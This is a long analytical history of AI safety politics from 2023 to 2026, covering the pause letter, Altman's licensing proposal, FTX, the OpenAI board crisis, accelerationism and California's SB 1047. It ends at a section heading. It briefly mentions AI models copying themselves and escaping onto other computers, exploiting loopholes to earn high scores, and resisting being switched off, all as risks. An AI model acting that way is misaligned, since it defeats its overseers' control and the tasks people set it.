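The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. They wanted developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. OpenAI had recently written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories said it already was.

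More than 30,000 people, including Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, eventually signed the letter. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, and none of the leading labs agreed to the pause. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

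Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, and he called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt. AI ethics scholars, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, complained that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected the workers and communities that AI companies were already harming.

Signing the institute's 2015 letter had required no sacrifice. A lab chief who signed the 2023 letter would have been promising to stop work, so the missing names are more informative than the famous ones. Musk's signature is hard to interpret because he had been warning about AI since 2014, but a pause would also have held back OpenAI while he hired researchers for a competitor.

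### One sentence about extinction

The heads of the labs did sign the next statement. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. So did the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who by then ran Inflection, and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, who had also signed the pause letter.

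The centre kept the statement short and free of commitments so that people who disagreed about policy could still agree on it. Zuckerberg, Nadella and Pichai did not sign, although senior colleagues of Nadella and Pichai did. Yann LeCun of Meta replied that superhuman AI could not be near the top of any list of existential risks, because it did not exist. The statement therefore shows what the founders of the specialised labs were willing to say, but it shows much less about the larger companies that supplied their money and computers.

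### Altman's licensing agency

Altman had testified before a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier, on 16 May. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a recording in which a clone of his voice read a speech that ChatGPT had written (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before, and several told reporters they were impressed.

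Altman proposed three measures:

- a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability, and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke the rules;
- safety standards that would test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping on to other computers;
- audits by independent experts.

Altman said that the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects working below that level. IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, preferred "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Under her approach, the law might restrict the use of AI in hiring. The agency Altman proposed could have stopped a company from building a model before anyone had found a use for it.

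During the hearing, Blumenthal read out a line from Altman's 2015 blog that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal supposed that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist on the same panel who had signed the pause letter, then pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, though he signed the statement about it two weeks later.

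### What governments did

Neither Congress nor the White House created a licensing agency. Governments settled for promises and reports.

| Date in 2023 | Measure | What the labs had to do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | White House commitments | Test models before release, with outside experts taking part; protect unreleased models from theft; develop ways to mark AI-made content | Voluntary; several promises covered only models more powerful than those already released |
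| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | Report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, and share safety test results | Binding, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley Park summit, Britain | Let governments test new models before and after release | Voluntary |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the July commitments, and eight more companies joined in September. Biden's order made part of this legally binding under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that, so the rule probably applied to no model then on the market. Still, the United States now had a mild version of the reporting rule that Altman had proposed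 in 2015.

At the Bletchley summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test models, but neither institute had the power to stop a release. Ahmed says in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that nothing substantive happened at the summit. This is too harsh, since the testing institutes were real.

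Ideas from a small community had reached senior politicians. Hendrix recalls that Senate leader Chuck Schumer, at one of the closed forums on AI he held that autumn, asked participants to estimate their "p(doom)", rationalist slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

Ahmed thinks attention to such speculative risks used up time that policymakers needed for everyday harms. Biden's order is partial evidence against this, because it also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. But she is right that time is limited, and Congress passed no broad law on either kind of harm.

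### Did the leaders mean it?

Many observers doubted that people selling AI so eagerly really feared it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found it ironic that companies voiced concern about harm while rapidly releasing the systems responsible for it. Others suspected that the warnings were advertising, because they made the products seem very powerful.

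The leaders probably did not invent their fears to sell products, because Altman and Shane Legg had both voiced them years before they had any products to sell. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda of AI safety to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and others published in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. They described, among other things, how a machine can earn a high score by exploiting a loophole in its instructions, and how hard it is to supervise work that people cannot easily check.

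People can sincerely fear AI and still act in their own interest, however, and their conduct is a better guide to which took priority. In 2015 Altman suggested that, past some point, developers should work on computers with no network connection. On 23 March 2023, the day after the pause letter appeared, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and use other companies' services. Altman may well have thought GPT-4 was far from dangerous enough to need the precaution he had suggested, but OpenAI made that judgment itself.

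Altman was also less welcoming of regulation that might soon apply to OpenAI. Eight days after his Senate testimony, he said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, a broad law then under negotiation. He withdrew the remark two days later. In June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the draft. This is only moderate evidence that his support for regulation was insincere, since he could believe in regulation and still think a particular law was bad. But it suggests he wanted rules for future, more dangerous systems and few new burdens on the ones OpenAI was selling. In 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

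### Who would gain from licences?

The simplest argument that Altman's licensing plan would lead to regulatory capture is that large companies could bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with a licence costs $20 million a year. That is 1 per cent of the budget of a lab that spends $2 billion a year, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $40 million. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made this argument in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), warning that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench them further.

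Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies that already had vast resources. He said start-ups building less dangerous systems would be exempt and would gain an advantage. For example, a licence required only of companies that spend at least $100 million would cost a small start-up nothing.

But a challenger that spends $150 million on its first frontier model still loses 13 per cent of its budget, while the established lab loses 1 per cent. Levine's answer works for companies that stay small, but Raji's worry still applies to those trying to catch up. Which matters more depends on the threshold and the cost, and Altman did not specify either in his testimony.

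Licensing could also rule out open models. If a licence required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, Meta could not comply while publishing the weights, however much it spent. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture by spreading fear. Hassabis rejected the charge. LeCun's employer and those of the three men he accused all had an obvious interest in the outcome.

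### The fellows in Congress

Politico extended the argument from the companies to the donors around them. In 2022 Open Philanthropy in effect created the Horizon Institute for Public Service and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. By October 2023 Horizon was paying more than a dozen people to work on AI and related subjects in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law with the Republican Josh Hawley, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

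In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank, sent several people a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the draft was not final. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biological risks. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing and became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND said that its funders did not influence its analysis and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic.

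Federal law allows non-profits to pay congressional fellows, and scientific societies have long done so. But Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should stay away from subjects where their funder wants a particular policy. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The funders denied directing the fellows. Levine said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing them. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, and did not steer them to particular offices. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants need not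 hold any particular worldview.

The critics may have a point even if these denials are entirely true. A donor that pays for expertise in one subject makes that subject more prominent, even if it never gives instructions. Zwetsloot answered that Congress lacked technical staff of its own and that he hoped such fellowships would become unnecessary.

The commercial version of the accusation is weaker. Anthropic was the lab closest to Open Philanthropy, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. Yet Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", which would be odd if the network had been working for the labs' profits. Moskovitz also pledged to give any returns from his Anthropic investment to his philanthropic work. The simplest explanation is that people promoted licences because they feared AI, though the licences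 could still have protected a few large companies.

### Inside the AI safety community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how these beliefs spread. Ahmed says in the Hendrix interview that they began the research in 2022 because Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was putting a lot of money into a small, close-knit community, and they wanted to see how the money would affect it. They wondered whether anyone would still care about the subject a year later.

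Ahmed and her colleagues treated the people involved as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their qualitative study examines web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed told Overthink that they looked at the Future Fund's grants and at 80,000 Hours' job listings and advice. She has also interviewed people in the field and worked with the same colleagues on a companion study of what alignment researchers do each day.

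Ahmed and colleagues conclude that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one community, whose social life and research strengthened each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, looks for a career that reduces AI risk, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the community's forums. Her friendships, reading and career all come to depend on the same ideas. By then, people like her also work in universities and policy organisations.

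Funding brought more people into the field. Ahmed says some professors accepted Future Fund grants, which freed them from teaching for a term, without looking into the donor's larger aims. Researchers also posted work on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. This sped up research, but it meant that the people checking a claim often shared the assumptions behind it.

The study explains how a belief gained influence, not whether it is true. Climate scientists also share training, funders and conferences, and those ties don't make their findings false. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety was unusually insular. The review of their own paper had a weakness close to the one they found in the forums. The editors of the journal issue told Hendrix that contributors had reviewed one another's work because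 earlier reviewers had disliked papers critical of power in computing.

Bo and colleagues write that the field has since responded to such criticism by broadening to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems. Independent checking may still be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an outside test of its central claim, although nine openly discussed their limitations. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with such a test could be as high as 28 per cent.

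Ahmed does not admire the movement, so her finding that most of the people she interviewed were "very earnest" is more persuasive. Most of them were not the executives who testified in Washington, but those executives needed to hire people like them, and a lab chief who publicly dismissed the danger would have found it harder to do so.

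## How did effective altruism lose its standing in Silicon Valley?

Effective altruism (EA) lost much of its standing in Silicon Valley between November 2022 and November 2023. First the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the movement lost one of its two largest donors. A year later OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but had to reinstate him within days, and many investors and engineers blamed EA. By then some of them had adopted a rival ideology, effective accelerationism, whose followers thought that caution about AI was the real danger. Meanwhile, politicians were taking the risks of AI, EA's main worry, more seriously than ever.

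### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried had been the best-known example of "earning to give", taking a highly paid job to donate most of the income. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, including $10 million to the vaccine start-up HelixNano.

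In early November customers began to doubt that FTX had their money and rushed to withdraw it. FTX could not repay them because it had secretly passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he received a 25-year prison sentence.

The Future Fund's team, which included William MacAskill, resigned the day before the bankruptcy. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many it had promised.

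*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations working on AI. But $500 million of that was its investment in Anthropic, so the others shared roughly $30 million. Even a modest grant could pay a small research group's salaries for a year.

Some groups also feared having to return money they had already spent. American bankruptcy law lets administrators recover certain gifts an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed, because the company received nothing in return that its creditors could share. In 2023 FTX's administrators demanded that the Center for AI Safety provide records of the $6.5 million it had received from FTX. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay about $27 million, everything FTX had given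 it in 2022.

The largest loss was future funding that longtermists had expected, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Without it, AI safety researchers depended heavily on one funder. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave the field $63.6 million in 2024, almost five times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn.

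### Was the philosophy to blame?

Bankman-Fried took expected value more literally than most people. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would take a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some qualifications, that he would take the bet and keep taking it.

Each round of that bet multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by 22 per cent. But the chance of having anything left after all ten is about 0.1 per cent. The average looks good only because it includes one very unlikely but extremely valuable outcome, and the same is true of some longtermist calculations.

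In a reply to the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, one member of the EA forum pointed out a further mistake. Bankman-Fried seemed to think that a donor who gambled could at worst end up with nothing to give, but such a donor could do far worse by also ruining his customers and disgracing the causes he supported.

This is a good reason to distrust simple expected-value reasoning, but it doesn't establish that EA caused the fraud. Leading effective altruists condemned it at once, and people with no such philosophy also steal from customers. It is easier to blame the movement's leaders for promoting Bankman-Fried. In the same discussion, former colleagues recalled that many of Alameda's early staff left together in 2018 after quarrelling with him. One said he told people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, though he expected them to think he was exaggerating. Another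 effective altruist wrote that almost everyone he had asked advised him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people. He still took FTX's money, partly so that better donors would have more to spend elsewhere.

These recollections date from after the collapse, and some of the former colleagues disputed each other's details. Nobody in the discussion claimed to have foreseen fraud on such a scale. But the warnings circulated privately while prominent effective altruists praised Bankman-Fried in public, and members who learned this later had reason to feel misled.

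### What effective altruists thought afterwards

Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, asked 1,312 effective altruists about the FTX crisis in December 2022. On a ten-point scale, respondents rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. The crisis had given 58 per cent concerns about the organisations that run the movement, but only 25 per cent had new concerns about its principles. Thirty-one per cent had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38 per cent said they were less likely to associate with effective altruism.

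People who prioritized global poverty were more troubled by FTX than those who prioritized AI and other existential risks, and more inclined to distance themselves from the movement. FTX may therefore have left the movement more focused on AI, although the survey could not include people who had already left.

After FTX collapsed, people's behaviour towards EA changed more than their opinions of it. About 70 per cent fewer people took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2023 than in 2022. EA's newsletter gained almost 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month afterwards. Part of the decline probably had causes other than damage to EA's reputation, since MacAskill had promoted a book in 2022 and FTX had paid for some of the movement's recruitment.

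A year later, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) surveyed 398 people for *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*. Average satisfaction had fallen from 6.99 to 6.77, and 41 per cent agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum. But satisfaction recovered to 7.11 in 2024, not significantly below its 2020 level. The people who remained were fairly content, partly because the least content had left.

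In AI policy, the collapse did surprisingly little damage at first. The lab chiefs signed the extinction statement only six months later.

### Five days at OpenAI

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Three others had left earlier that year, and the rest could not agree on replacements. The crisis then unfolded quickly:

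- **Friday 17 November:** The board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.
- **Sunday 19 November:** Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research team at Microsoft.
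- **Monday 20 November:** More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too and said he regretted his part.
- **Tuesday 21 November:** OpenAI announced late at night that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers and the software executive Bret Taylor joined him.

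The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, owned the computers they used, and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If they had left, the non-profit would have controlled a company with few staff and investors in revolt. Many employees were loyal to Altman and angry that nobody would explain his dismissal. They also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

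The board's only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner gave examples in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

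In sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Altman's defenders could point to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024. The lawyers found that trust had broken down, but that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him. They also found that the board's decision to remove him had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

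### Did effective altruism cause it?

Many people in the industry decided that effective altruism had lost its standing. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's first outside investors, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Only days earlier, he dismissed worries about the company's unusual structure, according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023).

Two directors had strong ties to the movement. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, which also funded her employer, a Georgetown University think tank. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, and MacAskill had named her among the movement's senior figures. Semafor also counted D'Angelo, but on weaker evidence, mainly that he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, and shared some of EA's concerns about AI.

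In September 2023, OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists". This is hard to believe of McCauley, who helped govern one of the movement's main charities, but the statement shows that the company was avoiding the label two months before the crisis.

The directors' votes are better evidence of EA's role in Altman's dismissal than their backgrounds are. Four directors dismissed him, and the two with strong EA ties could not have done it alone. They needed D'Angelo, whom Altman later accepted on the new board, and Sutskever, who supplied much of the case against Altman. Sutskever feared advanced AI, but he was a scientist and co-founder of OpenAI rather than a representative of EA. Shear, who became interim chief executive after the dismissal and had no part in it, also said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety.

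EA's ideas may still have affected how much risk the directors would take. During the crisis, Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Her position was defensible because OpenAI's legal duty was to humanity, but employees heard that a director would accept the loss of their work and savings. The board also approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Distrust of Altman best explains the dismissal, and a belief that the mission mattered more than the company's survival helps explain why the directors did not back down sooner.

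The directors also handled Altman's firing badly. They did not prepare investors or staff, and they gave only a one-line explanation, so Altman's supporters could supply their own. Semafor's reporter saw this as typical of a movement cut off from practical expertise. Toner has said that the directors kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them.

Before the outcome was known, Tallinn, who had backed both DeepMind and Anthropic, told Semafor that the crisis exposed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. If a board with full legal authority cannot dismiss a chief executive, the obvious alternative is law that binds every company. Many investors concluded instead that such boards should have less power.

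### The accelerationists

The investors' view already had a movement behind it, effective accelerationism (e/acc), which began in 2022 among pseudonymous writers on Twitter. They chose the name as a parody of EA. The best known, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded a company that designs AI chips. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. By then Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles.

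Verdon and his friends argued from physics that nature favours systems that capture energy and use it to grow, and that life, markets and intelligence are successive examples. They concluded that people should help civilisation to use more energy and become more intelligent. They distrusted any central authority that claimed to know which technologies were safe, and they thought AI would be more dangerous in the hands of a few approved companies than in everyone's hands.

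Andreessen gave the movement a more conventional argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He argued that rich countries can no longer rely on growing populations or new natural resources, so lasting growth must come from technology. He also argued that markets direct technology better than planners, because no planner has the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. He cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, while the rest goes to others. He listed existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considered enemies, and wrote that slowing AI would cost lives and that these preventable deaths were "a form of murder".

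The argument about lives has real force. Suppose AI would eventually prevent 5 per cent of each year's roughly 60 million deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to 3 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be about 0.4 points. Andreessen could answer that a delay would not lower the risk at all, or would raise it by putting China ahead. He may be right, but calling delay murder assumes that he is.

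His history is also selective. Fear of nuclear power probably did lead to deaths, because countries burned coal instead. But in 1960 a cautious American official kept the drug thalidomide off the market, sparing thousands of families the birth defects it caused elsewhere. Nordhaus himself is best known for calculating how much carbon emissions harm the economy, and he supports taxing them. Markets work well when producers pay for the damage they do, but no AI company could pay for a global catastrophe.

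In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen had dismissed the danger more directly, writing that AI is mathematics and code and has no wish to kill anyone. This misses Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on malice.

The appeal to physics is the weakest part of e/acc. Even if systems that use more energy tend to prevail in nature, it doesn't follow that people should prefer them, since a forest fire also releases energy quickly. The founders of e/acc wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life, which is close to what Musk says Larry Page told him. Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably meant that they wanted cheaper energy and less regulation.

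Their worry about concentrated power deserves more respect, and some people who fear AI share it. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that mainly help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, while taking more care with AI. He shares most of Andreessen's optimism but doesn't assume that every technology is equally safe.

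It is hard to say how many minds the accelerationists changed. Peter Thiel had made similar arguments in 2007, and Andreessen's firm had a financial interest in AI start-ups. But e/acc made opposition to AI safety fashionable among engineers. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman a month after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, the board's critics could draw on an existing argument that cautious idealists were destroying something valuable.

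### Criticism from AI ethics

Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, attacked EA for nearly the opposite reason. In Wired on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, she argued that EA's donors had financed a dangerous race in the name of AI safety. In her view, they had helped create companies such as OpenAI and drawn students towards work on imaginary future machines, while real systems were being used to exploit workers and concentrate power.

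Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the argument in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older movements that hope to improve or surpass the human species through technology, in some cases by spreading into space. Gebru and Torres traced all seven outlooks to twentieth-century eugenics and found that they shared its preoccupation with ranking intelligence.

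According to Silva's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper in *Whose Safety?* (2026), believers expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction, which makes them more eager to build it first. Gebru and Torres proposed building systems with a narrow, defined purpose instead. Engineers can test a translation program against its task, but nobody can specify a complete test for a machine meant to do everything.

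The strongest evidence for their view is that several people who feared AGI did found labs to build it. The acronym is less helpful because it covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt, Altman wants to build AGI, and many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets for African children. The history of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Some early transhumanists were eugenicists, but a machine that resists being switched off would be dangerous no matter who first imagined it.

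The critics' complaint about priorities is stronger. Asked about present harms in 2023, Max Tegmark said that other issues would no longer matter "once we're all extinct". That is true, but whether the next dollar should go to preventing extinction also depends on how likely extinction is and how much the dollar would help.

Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences from their titles and abstracts. The share about safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of this contrast comes from the method, which put each paper in only one category and defined research on discrimination as ethics. Most of the growth in safety research came while EA's reputation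 was at its lowest.

### Dropping the name

After FTX collapsed, many effective altruists stopped using the name but still promoted its ideas. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, only 6 per cent of respondents said they had permanently stopped promoting EA ideas or projects, while 31 per cent said they still promoted them but had stopped referring to "EA". Anthropic's leaders did much the same when interviewers asked about EA.

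Open Philanthropy, whose name had never mentioned effective altruism, became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had begun advising many donors besides Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and that people often confused it with better-known groups. The word "open" had also become less accurate, because staff no longer published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert.

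The explanation for the new name does not mention effective altruism, and the stated reasons are plausible on their own. Other donors contributed more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice as much by November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) also listed its early support for AI safety among its main achievements, so it was not disowning the work. The new name may have reassured wealthy donors who disliked EA's reputation, but that is a guess.

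By late 2026 the movement was growing again, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times. Zachary Robinson said "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York that October, but he gave no figures, so the evidence is modest. The movement's publicity came largely from opponents, including a White House memo writer who accused effective altruists of caring more about shrimp than families.

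Effective altruists' demographics make them an easy target for a Republican administration. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of them leaned left, about 69 per cent were men, and the average age was 32. Some people at the New York conference had themselves needed persuading about AI, including Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, who told AFP that he had at first found the movement's interest in it "a little bit off-putting" but had since decided he was wrong.

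## How did AI companies go from asking for regulation to resisting it?

OpenAI changed its position in two steps. In 2024 it opposed a California safety law because it wanted national rules instead, and in 2025 it asked for the national rules to be voluntary. Google and Meta had never asked for a licensing agency, but they also pressed for fewer legal duties once a friendlier government took office. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, from opposing licences in 2023 to paying for political campaigns in favour of AI laws by 2026.

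### California's SB 1047

On 7 February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and had earlier organised the statement on extinction risk from AI that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed. SB 1047 therefore tested whether the signatories would accept a law about the danger they had warned about.

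In its final form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with expensive modifications of them. A developer of such a model would have had to:

- protect it from theft and be able to shut it down, before training began;
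- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish a version without trade secrets;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", and keep back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of it;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could take the company to court.

The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed serious crimes with little human supervision. Other harms counted only if they were about as grave. The bill did not cover biased hiring software, bad medical advice, or information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

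Under the bill, a company whose violation caused harm could have faced a fine of up to 10 per cent of what it had spent on computing to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing had cost $1 billion, a first fine could have reached $100 million. But the bill was milder than the licensing agency Altman had proposed to the US Senate in 2023, because nobody would have needed the state's permission to train or release a model.

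### The companies' objections

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) described an intense lobbying campaign against what would, in effect, have become the national standard.

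ThePrint reported that Meta told Wiener the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it published its models' weights. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, which addressed one complaint from open-source programmers. But the duty of reasonable care also covered copies that other people had modified with a modest amount of further training. If a stranger downloaded a Llama model, trained away its safeguards and used it to attack a power grid, a court could ask whether Meta should have foreseen this. Meta could reduce that risk by testing how easily people could remove the safeguards, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

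OpenAI (2024) gave different reasons in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company supported the aim of developing frontier models safely. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the necessary experts, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. He said states could make rules about deepfakes and bias in hiring. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

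Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He had a good point. The bill applied to any company that did business in California, so a developer could not escape it by moving to Texas. To avoid it, a developer would have had to withhold its models from a state with almost 40 million people.

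Kwon's preference for federal rules was reasonable, since one national standard is easier to follow than several state ones, but Congress had not passed such a law. The federal measures he praised were voluntary commitments, pending bills, and Biden's executive order, which a new president could cancel immediately.

Researchers and politicians were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, while Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs signed a letter supporting the bill, including some whose employers opposed it. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that amendments in August had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still saw substantial problems in its basic design.

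### Anthropic's two letters

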